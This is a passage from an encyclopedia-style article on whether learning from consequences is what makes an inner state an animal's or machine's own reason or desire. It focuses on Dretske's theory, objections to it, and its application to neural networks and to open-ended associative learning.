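# Learning from consequences as the threshold for genuine reasons and desires

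## What it means for a reason or a desire to be an agent's own

In the philosophy of mind, some theorists hold that an internal state of an animal or machine becomes that system's own reason for acting, or its own desire, only when learning from consequences has put the state in control of behaviour. A system learns from consequences when the results of its earlier behaviour lastingly change what it does, as when a rat that gets food for pressing a lever comes to press it more. The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave the view its best-known form in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Other philosophers and biologists have since proposed their own versions, and the debate now extends to artificial neural networks, which engineers produce by training.

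A household thermostat is the usual starting case. Inside it, a strip made of two metals bends as the temperature changes, and when the room gets cold enough, the strip closes a circuit that turns on the heating. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* uses the device to illustrate the bare structure of explanation by belief and desire. The thermostat closes the switch because it "wants" the room to be warmer and "thinks" that closing the switch will make it so. Few people would say that it literally wants or thinks anything. Somebody connected the strip to the furnace, and could have connected it to something else. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a thermostat that opens a garage door on warm days. Perhaps the owner wanted to cool the house, let the dog out, or play a joke. The strip would bend the same way in each case, so the purpose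 seems to be the owner's.

*Building Belief* (Stich 1990) describes a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a lever that can deliver food. The experimenter closes a switch that lights a lamp in the cage and connects the lever to the food dispenser, so pressing the lever delivers food only while the lamp is on. At the start of training, the lamp produces some perceptual state in the rat, but that state has no effect on the rat's paws. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the lamp is lit, and food arrives. After enough repetitions, a hungry rat presses the lever as soon as the lamp comes on.

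The rat differs from the thermostat in how its inner state came to be connected to its output. Dretske calls whatever set up such a connection its structuring cause. A person connected the thermostat's metal strip to the furnace, whereas the rat's perceptual state became connected to the lever press because food arrived after presses made in the light. Carrying information doesn't distinguish the rat, since Dretske (1983) argues in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* that a fuel gauge or a thermometer carries information about the world whether or not anyone appreciates the fact. Having an inner cause of the output doesn't either, since the metal strip is one. The experimenter designed the box and may have purposes for the rat's pressing, but could get the rat to press only by way of an appetite it already had.

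The comparison is suggestive, but it does not show that learning is what matters, because rats differ from thermostats in many other ways. *The Road to Wanting*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists learning from how events turn out as one of several components that a thermostat lacks. A thermostat also makes no predictions and does not search through possible actions for one that would work. If its thermometer sticks at a low reading, it runs the heater indefinitely. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* emphasizes variety instead. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical mechanism covers them all, so "it wants food" describes a pattern that physiology would miss. That would be equally true of an animal born with all these behaviors, without having learned any of them.

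### Reasons, desires and borrowed purposes

Here, a reason is a belief or desire whose content, meaning what it is about, explains why an agent did something. In Lockery and Stich's example, a man called Fred walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. Many philosophers now use the word differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes the considerations that favour an action, those in the light of which the agent acts (motivating reasons), and the facts that explain the action. Othello kills Desdemona in the light of her supposed infidelity, which is not a fact, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. According to the entry, the view that motivating reasons are mental states is now a minority position. This difference in usage doesn't affect the dispute over learning, which concerns what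 explains behaviour, because Othello's belief explains the killing on either usage.

A desire is a state directed at an outcome that moves the agent to bring the outcome about. Theories differ on what else a desire requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The belief condition is needed because without it, any disposition to produce a result would count as a desire for that result. A person who tends to stutter would then desire to stutter, and a thermostat would desire a warm room. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to the appearance of goodness, to attention, or to learning from rewards.

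An inner state that looks like a reason or a desire raises three separate questions: whether the state causes the behaviour, whether its content explains the behaviour, and whether the purpose is the system's own or comes from a designer.

Even if a belief causes a movement, its content may not help explain that movement. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske's example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant nothing. Fred's case raises the same worry. If a neuroscientist can trace every impulse from Fred's brain to his leg muscles, it is unclear what remains for the content of his belief to explain.

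The thermostat also shows that a system's states can have content that is not the system's own. Lockery and Stich point out that the engineer wired in the strip because its bending varies with the temperature. What the strip indicates therefore helps to explain why the heating comes on, but it does so through the engineer's beliefs and aims, which a theory of reasons was supposed to account for. Written words also get their meaning from people. Shea (2018) explains in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that "cat" is plausibly about cats because it makes people think of cats, but thoughts cannot all get their meaning from a further interpreter, or the explanation would never end. Some meaning has to be underived. Those who make learning the threshold are looking for purposes that are also underived.

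Natural selection can give a trait a function without anyone intending it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but hearts still exist because the pumping, not the noise, kept the ancestors of today's animals alive. Philosophers of biology call pumping the heart's selected-effects function, meaning what the trait is for, as fixed by the past effects that explain why it exists or persists. The function also sets a standard of success, so a heart that stops pumping has failed at something, whereas a melting glacier has not. Shea counts learning with feedback as another source of functions, alongside natural selection and the persistence of organisms. On that view, the rat's perceptual state acquires a function during the rat's own lifetime, roughly that of signalling when to press.

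Having a function is not enough to make a reason or desire something's own, though, since the heart has a function but wants nothing. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) distinguishes having a function from having a goal in this way, and also discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change. Although no designer gave the plant this purpose, it seems odd to say that it changes colour for reasons of its own. This raises the question of why learning should give the rat something that evolution did not give the plant, a challenge Butlin credits to Daniel Dennett. One reply is that plants and simple artefacts would count as agents without a learning requirement, but Butlin calls this reply simple but unsatisfying. One might add that an agent needs some independence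 from the information that went into its initial form. Butlin accepts the learning requirement without claiming to have fully justified it.

This kind of independence is probably the best available way to explain what "own" means. The rat's genes contain nothing about lamps and levers, but they do account for its liking for food and its ability to learn. Its independence is therefore a matter of degree, and someone who thinks inherited purposes are borrowed will think the rat still has some borrowed purposes.

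### How animals and networks learn

In 1911, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the principle behind the rat's training, which he named the law of effect. The law, reproduced in Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect*, is that when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, other things being equal, and so more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort has a greater effect. Thorndike thought that this law and one other explained all learning, according to the text at Classics in the History of Psychology.

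On Thorndike's theory, a rat could learn from consequences without desiring them, because learning forms connections only from stimulus to response. In Hearst's account of the theory, a satisfying effect merely stamps in the connection, and the animal comes to feel like making the response without expecting anything to follow. A rat that learned this way would press a lever because food had followed earlier presses, but nothing in it would be directed at future food. Whether real rats are like this is a question for experiment.

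Psychologists distinguish instrumental learning, also called operant conditioning, from classical conditioning. In instrumental learning, the reward depends on what the animal does, as when it gets food only if it presses a lever. In classical conditioning, the reward depends only on a stimulus. Pavlov's dogs got meat powder after a bell whatever they did, and they came to salivate at the bell. Classical training traditionally attaches a new stimulus to a movement that the reinforcer already produces, while instrumental training can attach one to many sorts of movement. Strictly, only instrumental learning is learning from the consequences of behaviour. Lockery and Stich nonetheless argue that Dretske's account fits both, since in both an inner state gains control of a movement because of the stimulus it indicates.

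Artificial neural networks learn differently. A network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights determine the network's output for a given input. In training, a program scores the output, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would improve the score, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the better direction. Training repeats this step, called gradient descent, many times.

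In supervised learning, the feedback gives the correct output for each input. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It assigns a probability to every category, then the training program supplies the correct label and adjusts the weights to make that label more likely next time. AlexNet's answer to one image doesn't affect which image comes next.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the system acts and receives a reward score, which does not indicate the correct action. DQN, a system from 2015, learned to play Atari games from the screen's pixels and the changing game score. Its moves affect what appears on the screen next, and a move that scores no points now may be the only way to a high score later. The learning method therefore has to assign credit for a reward to the earlier moves that led to it. RL can also use gradient descent to adjust the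 weights, so it differs from supervised learning in its feedback and in the system's influence on its own later inputs.

Developers often stop changing a model's weights once training is over. The resulting frozen model still turns inputs into outputs, but its weights no longer change with use. A frozen language model may still behave differently at the end of a conversation than at the beginning, because the earlier text is part of its input. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effects last only as long as the text remains in the input.

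### The threshold claim

The claim is that an internal state is an agent's own reason or desire only if it came to control behaviour through the agent's own learning from consequences. People drawn to this claim may mean quite different things by it.

The claim may be that learning is necessary for having reasons or desires of one's own. On Dretske's 1983 account, for example, beliefs involve inner structures that acquired their information-carrying role through learning. One clear case of an unlearned reason would refute the claim, and Ludwig proposes one in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993). If you became convinced that somebody, perhaps yourself, had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain what that person did by citing reasons.

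Or they may mean that learning is sufficient, so that any state which gains control in this way is a reason or a desire. AlexNet is a problem for this view. A pattern of activity inside the network comes to produce the answer "panda" because that pattern occurs with pictures of pandas. Butlin argues that this meets Dretske's conditions for agency, though the network pursues no goal. One can accept the example and still think that learning is necessary. Butlin takes roughly this position and adds a condition about the kind of learning.

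On the weakest reading, learning of the right kind is good evidence that a state is the agent's own, but something else makes it so. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka similarly use open-ended learning as a marker in their work on the origins of consciousness. Ludwig's newcomer is not a counterexample to this reading, because a state can be the agent's own even when that evidence is absent. But learning then does not make anything a reason, so the theorist still has to explain what does.

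One of three disputes in the rest of the debate is whether learning from consequences is too common to distinguish creatures that want things from those that don't. *Aplysia*, a sea slug, pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. When experimenters paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail, the gill response to that neuron grew stronger, but the response to an unpaired neuron did not. That was classical conditioning, but Lockery and Stich report that the animal or its close relatives can also learn from the consequences of their behavior (instrumental learning), and they take Dretske to be committed to "proto-beliefs" in sea slugs. Some readers will accept that, while others will conclude that the threshold is in the wrong place.

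Another dispute is whether gradient training counts as a model's own learning. A training program calculates the changes and applies them to the weights, somewhat like the installer who sets the thermostat. On the other hand, no engineer chooses the individual weights, the changes depend on what the network itself did, and rats also learn without choosing how their synapses change.

The remaining dispute is whether a model that no longer learns can still want anything. The answer depends partly on whether a theory defines desire by a system's past or its present abilities. Dretske's theory appeals to the history that gave a state its role, and a frozen model has a history of training. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, which seems to require that the system can still learn. If a rat lost all capacity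 to learn tonight, it might well press the lever for food tomorrow, and the two theories could imply different answers about whether it still wanted food.

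## Dretske: a state becomes a reason when learning gives it control of behaviour

Dretske came to animal learning through a problem about people. Kim (1991), in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, traces the problem to a thesis usually associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson, that reasons make sense of an action by being among its causes. Dretske held a strong form of this thesis. In a 1989 paper quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, he wrote that if beliefs and desires had no causal relevance to behaviour, he did not see why they would be worth having. He thought one could reject "at the outset" any theory on which a thing's meaning makes no causal difference.

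*Explaining Behavior* begins with the problem that arises for explaining actions by reasons if nerve impulses alone can account for a walk to the kitchen. Dretske went there for a beer, and he thinks he knows this without a biologist telling him. In a passage that Lockery and Stich quote, he says that giving up this authority over why we act would mean giving up a conception of ourselves as agents. Dretske (2004) still says that materialists, who hold that the mind is physical, have a hard time explaining how mental states could affect behaviour at all.

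One worry is about competition between the belief and the nerve impulses. The other is that a belief is about beer partly because of how something in the head relates to things outside it, but muscles respond only to the signals that reach them. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, illustrates the second worry with bricks from Hoboken, since where a brick comes from makes no difference to what it can break. According to Ludwig, Dretske admitted in 1991 that his book had not clearly separated the two worries, and agreed that his account should mainly address the second.

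### Behaviour as a process

Dretske starts by shifting what needs explaining from bodily movement to behaviour. A person's raising her arm is different from the arm's rising. In Lockery and Stich's example, if Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, the arm moves but Bonnie hasn't done anything, because the main cause of the movement lies outside her. Dretske therefore identifies behaviour with a process in which some internal state C causes a bodily movement M, which is only the product of the process. Explaining the behaviour means explaining why C causes M.

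One can explain this by a triggering cause or a structuring cause. The triggering cause is the event that sets the process off now, and the structuring cause is whatever made the system one in which C leads to M rather than something else. In Dretske's example, a duke stands up when the queen enters the room. Her entrance causes him to believe that she is entering, and this belief makes him stand. But one can also ask why the belief makes him stand rather than wave or do nothing. Presumably the answer has to do with how he learned court manners. Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) uses the example of a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. Dretske proposes that biological events trigger human behaviour and facts about representation structure it, so biology and psychology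 explain different things.

Whether a cause is triggering or structuring depends on which effect is being explained. Suppose that an electrician connects a thermostat to a furnace on Tuesday, and the heating comes on when the temperature drops on Friday. The electrician's work is a triggering cause of the connection. It is also a structuring cause of what happens on Friday, because the cold would not have turned on the heating without the connection. Ludwig notes that Dretske made this relativity clear only in a 1993 paper. It implies that a structuring cause always lies in the past. Since Dretske holds that anyone who asks for an agent's reasons is asking for a structuring cause, every such question becomes a question about the agent's history. Ludwig finds this implausible on its face, apart from his example of the person who has existed for five minutes.

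### From indication to belief

The next ingredient is indication. An internal state is an indicator of some condition F if it reliably goes with F. Lockery and Stich's example comes from outside biology's nervous systems altogether: a wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year. They describe indication as a strong correlation. Ludwig reports a stricter definition, which Dretske made explicit in a 1990 reply to reviewers. C indicates F just in case

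P(F | C, B) = 1,

where B stands for certain fixed background conditions. In other words, while those conditions hold, C never occurs without F.

An indicator can indicate many things at once. If the tree grew in a dry place, the wide ring may also indicate heavy rainfall that year. Beliefs can be false, but nothing can indicate what isn't so. Dretske therefore needs to explain how a state can be wrong. He says that C represents F when C has the function of indicating F. If the background conditions fail, C may occur without F, and C has then failed to perform its function. A fuel gauge with a stuck needle is wrong about the tank in this sense.

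The rat in the Skinner box is supposed to show how a state can get a function without anyone giving it one, as people do with the fuel gauge. Suppose that a tone sometimes sounds, independently of the lamp, and that the rat has one internal state that indicates the lamp and another that indicates the tone. The rat happens to press the lever 100 times. The lamp is on for 50 of these presses, which all bring food, and off for the other 50, which bring none. The tone sounds during half of the presses in each group. So all 50 presses that occur with the lamp state bring food, but only 25 of the 50 that occur with the tone state do, the same as for presses in silence. With further training, the lamp state, but not the tone state, comes to cause pressing.

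The electrical or chemical properties of the two states might be much alike, so they can't fully explain this difference. If the wiring from the eyes and ears had been swapped, each state would have indicated what the other now indicates, and the other state would have gained control of the paw. So the state causes pressing partly because of what it indicates. Dretske uses "recruitment" for the process by which an indicator gains control of a movement because of what it indicates. On his account, recruitment also gives the state the function of indicating the lamp, and with it "a genuine meaning".

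Lockery and Stich add that the rat probably has many internal states that indicate the lamp, some near the eye and others deeper in the brain. Since they all indicate the same thing, indication can't explain why one of them gained control of the behaviour and another didn't. The explanation must appeal to something else, such as anatomy. This seems harmless to Dretske's account. He only needs indication to explain why a lamp indicator gained control instead of a tone indicator, and it does.

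Dretske's account needs nervous systems to contain something like C and M, and Lockery and Stich think they do. States of the visual and touch systems vary with what stimulates them, and artificially stimulating the right regions of the brain and spinal cord can produce scratches, twitches and blinks. Dretske's comparison with an electrician misleadingly suggests that learning creates a new connection, whereas in *Aplysia* it strengthens an existing one. Lockery and Stich argue that this doesn't matter, because one can still ask why that connection grew stronger when others did not. Their physiological evidence came mainly from classical conditioning, though, and they say that researchers then knew little about how instrumental learning works in the brain.

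Dretske calls the recruited state a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". He adopts the philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong's idea that a belief is a map by which we steer. A map left in a drawer doesn't steer anyone. The metal strip in a thermostat does control the heating, but only because of what an engineer knew about it. The rat's lamp state came to control the rat's behaviour because of what it indicated to the rat itself.

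### Pure and derived desires

A rat that has just eaten may see the lamp and leave the lever alone, because the lamp state produces the behaviour only together with a motivational state, in this case hunger. Dretske therefore describes the lamp state's function as indicating the conditions in which M will follow if the right motivational state is also present.

Dretske holds that hunger is a desire for food because it makes food reinforcing. It isn't enough that hunger helps to cause pressing, because that would equally make it a desire to press. An animal has what Dretske calls a pure desire for a result R if R strengthens the behaviour that leads to it. Ludwig spells this out as a tendency to build a link between an indicator and a movement when the movement results in R while the indicator is present.

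This makes the desire part of the structuring explanation too. If a well-fed rat went through the same training, with the same lamp, presses and pellets, its brain might form no link between the lamp state and pressing. The explanation of why the lamp state came to cause pressing in the hungry rat must include both what the state indicated and what the rat wanted.

Most human desires aren't like this, since nobody has an inborn tendency to repeat whatever leads to a bus ticket. Dretske treats such desires as derived from other desires through beliefs. For example, a woman wants a ticket because she wants to get home and believes she needs a ticket to get there. If she finds out that the buses are free today, she stops wanting a ticket but still wants to get home. Her desire to get home may itself derive from another desire and belief. Such chains end in what Dretske calls pure desires, since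 a creature can have a pure desire for R without believing that R leads to anything else.

Learning therefore plays a different part in desire than it does in belief. The lamp state becomes a belief only when training recruits it, but a rat can be disposed to learn from food before it has learned anything from food. If that disposition is a pure desire, then an untrained rat may already want food, although the desire doesn't yet explain anything the rat does in the way Dretske requires. On this account, a pure desire requires only the ability to learn from a certain result, but it becomes a reason for pressing only after the animal has learned.

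### Instinct, plants and designed machines

Butlin treats Dretske's account as a theory of minimal agency, meaning the most basic difference between agents and everything else. Dretske stated the requirement in a 1999 paper, quoted in Bauer's *Normativity without Artifice* (2007): "The thinking must explain the doing." For example, a cook may believe that her hand is touching a hot pan and pull her hand away, but if the withdrawal was a spinal reflex, her belief doesn't explain it.

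Dretske's 1999 example of a doer without purposes is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in summer. Paige and Whitham report in *Individual and population shifts in flower color by scarlet gilia* that individual plants shift from darker to lighter flowers during the flowering season, around the time that hummingbirds leave the area. Lighter flowers attract the remaining pollinator, a hawkmoth, and Paige and Whitham found that plants that make the shift reproduce more successfully than plants that don't. Dretske denies that the plant changes colour in order to attract pollinators, though botanists naturally describe it that way. His reason is that it would change colour whether or not doing so attracted any.

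Something similar is true of the rat. A trained rat presses the lever before the food arrives, so it would make today's press even if the dispenser had jammed. But it would not be pressing now if its earlier presses in the light had brought no food, whereas the plant would still change colour if no hawkmoth had ever visited it. Bauer discusses an old worry that explaining behaviour by its goal makes a future event cause a present one. The example helps with this worry, because the food that explains the rat's pressing is food it has already eaten.

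Dretske holds that natural selection explains which organisms exist, but not why any one of them behaves as it does. This is his answer to the objection that there might be no plants that change colour like this if the hawkmoths that visited the plant's ancestors had not preferred light flowers. Similarly, if an orchestra hires only musicians with perfect pitch, its hiring policy explains why everyone in the orchestra has perfect pitch, but not why the second oboist has it. Her genes and musical childhood would explain that. Selection explains why the meadow is full of plants that change colour, but this plant changes colour because of how it grew from its seed. Learning differs from selection because it changes the connections within a single rat instead of replacing one rat with another.

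Unlike the oboist, who would exist without the orchestra, the plant might not exist without the selection of its ancestors. So perhaps selection explains the plant's behaviour by explaining why the plant exists. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* argues against this kind of reasoning, on the grounds that what helps to explain a person's existence need not explain their traits. If an appendix helped someone's ancestors to survive, it helps to explain why that person exists, but it does not explain their opposable thumb. *Explaining Behavior* relies on the same distinction between explaining an organism's existence and explaining its behaviour.

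The appendix example shows that explaining existence is not enough, but it is less clear that selection never explains an individual's traits. Complex traits build up over many generations, and selection for the early stages made it much more likely that some later plant would inherit the rest. Dretske could grant this and still insist that the consequences of this plant's own behaviour played no part. That is true, but Dennett disputes whether this difference matters, and the argument from selection doesn't show that it does. Dretske denies that the plant has a purpose of its own but, as Bauer points out, he accepts in his work on representation that natural processes can give things functions.

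For Dretske, instinctive behaviour in animals, like the plant's behaviour, is not done for reasons. If an animal is born with an internal indicator of danger that already makes it run, the indicator may be useful, and its usefulness to ancestors may explain why there are such animals, but the results of this animal's own running don't explain why the indicator makes it run. This is a harsh conclusion about a newborn that runs from a predator, but it applies only to the inborn connection, so the same animal may act for reasons an hour later, when it has learned something.

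The verdict on designed machines, such as the thermostat that an engineer wired, has the same basis. *Can intelligence be artificial?* (Dretske, 1993) applies the requirement to intelligence. A set of notes on that paper, *Intelligence as a measure of information conversation ratio*, records two ways of thinking about intelligence. It may be like money, which everyone has in some amount, or like wealth, which only people with more than the average have. A computer that plays chess better than nearly anybody could be wealthy in this sense, but it would still be unclear whether it has any money. According to the notes, that depends on whether thought governs or explains what the machine does. If programmers installed every connection between its internal states and its moves, then on Dretske's theory the programmers' thoughts explain the moves.

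This excludes machines because of their origins, not their materials. A machine rewired by the results of its own behaviour could qualify, and Butlin's image classifier suggests the theory may admit such machines too easily. Even a fully designed machine might not stay excluded for long. An engineer could build in states that would later become representations. Suppose a factory copies the connections of a trained rat into a robot that can also learn. When the robot leaves the factory, its lamp state causes pressing only because of the copying. But if pressing in the light keeps bringing reinforcement, and the connection would otherwise fade, the state soon keeps its control over pressing because of what it indicates.

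Dretske might say that keeping control of behaviour isn't the same as being recruited to control it. That reply would be awkward if learning in real animals often strengthens existing connections. It seems better for him to accept that the robot has no reasons on the first day but may have some by the end of the week, even though its outward behaviour hasn't changed. Whether that is absurd depends on how much one thinks it matters whose purposes the behaviour serves.

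### Whether meaning does any causing

Ludwig's most serious objection concerns timing. During training, the lamp state gains control of the paw because it indicates the lamp. It acquires the function of indicating the lamp, and begins to represent anything, only once it has that control. By then it already causes pressing, so what it represents can't be what made it cause pressing. Its earlier indication did that, and mere indication, which tree rings also have, isn't belief.

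Dretske heard an early version of this objection at a conference in 1991. According to Ludwig, he replied that facts about representation are relevant to an explanation because they point to the facts that did the causing. For example, calling a patch of red skin a sunburn explains it by saying something about where it came from, although being a sunburn is not a further property that reddened the skin. Similarly, "it believes the light is on" might be a compressed report that something in the rat indicated the light when pressing was rewarded.

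Ludwig asks why, in that case, people don't simply cite the past indication. One could answer that they know nothing about indicators and find the compressed report easier to use. His other complaint, that a pointer to a cause isn't itself a cause, is harder to answer, because Dretske had said that any theory that makes meaning causally irrelevant should be rejected at the outset. By that standard, Dretske's reply concedes too much.

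Ludwig also tries to show that the account leads to nonsense. On Dretske's definition, to say that C represents the lamp is to say that C causes some movement because it indicated the lamp. Explaining the rat's pressing by what C represents then gives the following argument, slightly simplified:

1. C causes pressing because of the fact that C causes some movement because C indicated the lamp.
2. Whatever explains why C causes pressing also explains why C causes some movement.
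3. Therefore, C causes some movement because of the fact that C causes some movement because C indicated the lamp.

The conclusion includes the thing to be explained in its own explanation. If C's past indication explains the movement, the explanation is that past indication, not the further fact that it explains the movement. Ludwig adds that Dretske can't avoid this problem by dropping the explanatory part of the definition and saying that C represents whatever it once indicated. Nearly everything that has lasted for any length of time has indicated something, so nearly everything would then represent something.

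The second premise looks doubtful, however. A man's love of red may explain why he bought a red car without explaining why he bought a car, although buying a red car is a way of buying a car. We often explain why one thing happened rather than another, and a fact that explains one such contrast may not explain a different one. So this argument is weaker than the objection about timing, which doesn't depend on the premise.

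A related difficulty is identifying the structuring cause. Suppose that one rat learns to press a lever when a lamp is on, and another learns to pull a chain. Both have an internal state that means the lamp is on, but the states lead to different movements because pressing brought food to one rat and pulling brought food to the other. If the meaning of each state were its structuring cause, we would have to distinguish meanings so finely that the two rats' states meant different things. Otherwise the structuring cause is a larger fact about lamps, movements and food, and is not the same as the meaning. Dretske can reasonably reply that indication was only part of the cause, as a spark is only part of the cause of a fire. That would explain why the same meaning goes with different movements, but it wouldn't answer Ludwig, because the part that did the causing would still be indication that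 occurred in the past.

The competition with biology also returns, because a neuroscientist can explain both what triggered the press and how the connection formed, the latter by describing how the synapses changed after each pellet. Ludwig, following Kim, concludes that distinguishing structuring from triggering causes doesn't stop reasons from competing with physiology. He prefers to say that they need not compete. A desk's solidity and the electrostatic forces at its surface both explain why a computer doesn't fall through it, and these explanations don't compete because the solidity depends on the microstructure. Reasons might depend on the brain in a similar way.

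Dretske has a stronger reply here than Ludwig allows. Lockery and Stich observe that a complete account of the circuitry doesn't explain why one rat presses when the light comes on and its identical twin doesn't. The twins' brains differ because their histories differ, and an account of those histories has to mention the lamp and the dispenser. A description confined to the brain would include the arrival of every food signal, but not the arrangement in the cage that made those signals coincide with the lamp state. Lalor goes further and rejects the assumption that a mental state's causal powers must depend only on its local microstructure. Lalor thinks even defenders of content's causal role, including Dretske, have conceded too much to people who worry about it.

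*Dretske and the causality of reasons* questions whether reasons have to be causes. In its example, a man is leaving to help a friend when his wife asks him to post a letter. Asked later why he posted it, he might say that he was on his way to his friend. This helps to make sense of what he did, but the belief that led him to the postbox was about his wife's request. The example shows that people use "reason" for more than the states Dretske had in mind, but it doesn't show that those states have no effect. The trip is also one of the causes of his posting the letter, since his wife wouldn't have asked him otherwise.

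The timing objection probably succeeds against Dretske's own formulation. Even if it does, the rat still differs from the thermostat, because the consequences of the rat's earlier behaviour explain why its internal state has the role it has. But Dretske would lose his main argument that this difference matters. He required learning because he thought it made meaning causally relevant. Anyone who wants to keep the requirement would need another reason for it, such as the idea that learning makes a purpose the animal's own.

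### One belief and many actions

The rat's lamp state causes pressing, but a human belief can cause many different behaviours. Ludwig gives the example of a man who believes that somebody has insulted him. He may do nothing if he is timid, but if he is quick to anger he may return the insult, hit the person or begin to plot their downfall. Next week, in another mood, he may react to the same belief differently. The possible reactions are endless, because what a belief leads to depends on the believer's other beliefs, desires and habits. Ludwig calls this the plasticity of behaviour.

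Recruitment links a state to a type of movement, M, so the content the state acquires can at most help to explain why it causes M. If the same state later causes a different movement, M′, how it came to cause M does not explain why. Yet unrehearsed actions are exactly the ones people explain by citing beliefs. Somebody who believes there is beer in the fridge may go to the kitchen, tell a guest to help himself, or decide not to stop at the shop, without having done any of these things before.

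Dretske could say that learning recruits a state for a role in which it causes different movements when combined with different beliefs and desires. Ludwig doubts that reinforcement can do this. A food pellet can strengthen a connection that was active just before the pellet arrived, but most of the role consists of what the state would do in situations that have not come up. It is also hard to see how reinforcement could fit the state's role to the distant fact it indicates, because what reinforces an animal depends on the stimuli that reach it, and these would have the same effect whatever distant fact the state indicated.

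Perhaps the consequences of action shape a general system for using information, and a new belief gets its role by entering that system. This would be much closer to how people seem to work, since a person can read about a beer sale in the newspaper and drive to it the same day. But the belief about the sale would not owe its control of behaviour to the results of earlier behaviour it had caused. Learning from consequences would then be a condition on the system, and Dretske's original claim, which concerned each state, would apply only to simple habits.

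*Content, intention, and explanation* raises the problem for longer stretches of behaviour. Sometimes each step changes the surroundings in a way that prompts the next. If a rat has to pull a chain to turn on a lamp and then press a lever, pulling the chain produces the light that prompts it to press. Such chaining can make a sequence coherent without a plan, so long as the animal's internal connections fit the structure of its environment. Other sequences are coherent without such prompts. Someone packing for a journey folds shirts, looks for a passport and cancels the milk, but the sight of a folded shirt does not prompt the search for a passport. Dretske's account applies naturally to single pieces of behaviour and could perhaps extend to chains of them, but a plan connects the steps in packing.

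### Whether a conditioned state is a belief

Dretske thought that an adult human's belief, such as his own about the beer, differs from a simple animal's proto-belief mainly in belonging to a much richer network of beliefs. Lockery and Stich object that the human belief is also far more specific. Oedipus believed that it would be good to marry Jocasta but not that it would be good to marry his mother, although they were the same woman. A man can believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without being able to tell diamonds from fakes. It is hard to see how an indicator's function could be that specific.

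They develop the point with Dretske's butterfly example. Monarchs store a noxious substance from the milkweed they eat, so a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. Viceroys have evolved to look like monarchs but taste fine. Suppose a bird has eaten many noxious monarchs, a viceroy or two, and one monarch that stored no poison. An internal state now makes it avoid anything with that appearance. That state might represent noxious monarchs, monarchs in general, or both monarchs and viceroys.

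On Dretske's formula, a state represents whichever condition explains why it gained control. Lockery and Stich take this to be the presence of noxious monarchs, since only they punished the bird. By the same reasoning, if a rat gets food for only some of its presses in the light, its internal state represents only the flashes that accompanied food. This seems wrong, because the rat also presses during the other flashes and can't tell the two kinds apart, so surely it learned about the light in general. If a state instead represents everything that sets it off, the rat's state covers every flash, but the bird's state covers viceroys as well as monarchs. The bird then makes no mistake when it avoids a harmless viceroy, and Lockery and Stich conclude that such states can never be false.

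Dretske made his stricter definition of indication explicit only after this argument appeared, and it changes the argument somewhat. If indication requires a probability of 1, then in a place where viceroys also trigger the bird's state, the state indicates that there is a monarch or a viceroy, not that there is a noxious monarch. So that is what it can come to represent. The bird can still misrepresent when background conditions change, for example if it avoids a painted paper butterfly. But a bird that avoids a viceroy still isn't mistaken, though mimicry is a tempting example of false belief because the bird seems to be. The definition also doesn't explain how Oedipus could have one belief about Jocasta without the other.

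Lockery and Stich grant that Dretske's explanation accounts for why one hungry bird avoids viceroys while another of the same species eats them. It combines facts about the bird's nervous system with facts about what the bird has encountered, and they call such explanations "quasi-intentional". They think research on animals should settle whether explaining animal behaviour requires anything closer to human belief, and they say they wouldn't be disappointed if it doesn't.

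## Ginsburg and Jablonka: open-ended learning as the threshold

Dretske's condition is easy to meet, since even a conditioned sea slug may have a proto-belief. Ginsburg and Jablonka draw a line much higher, at an open-ended kind of learning they call unlimited associative learning (UAL). *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) proposes UAL as a marker of the evolutionary transition to minimal consciousness, the simplest kind of experience, such as seeing a colour or feeling hungry. Their theory is about the origin of consciousness rather than of reasons, but it matters here because they think a new kind of goal came with that transition.

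### From habituation to open-ended learning

The simplest forms of learning, habituation and sensitization, don't involve associating one thing with another. In habituation, an organism responds less to a stimulus as it recurs, and in sensitization, a strong stimulus makes it respond more to later ones. In *Living and Experiencing*, a 2024 reply to critics, Jablonka and Ginsburg report that single-celled ciliates and amoebae can learn in one or both of these ways. Neither is a form of learning from consequences, because the change depends on which stimuli arrive, regardless of what the organism did in response.

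Limited associative learning connects only simple stimuli and movements with something good or bad, as in the conditioning of *Aplysia*'s gill reflex. Plants may lack even this ability. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) point out in *The learning-consciousness connection* that the one study reporting it in pea plants failed to replicate.

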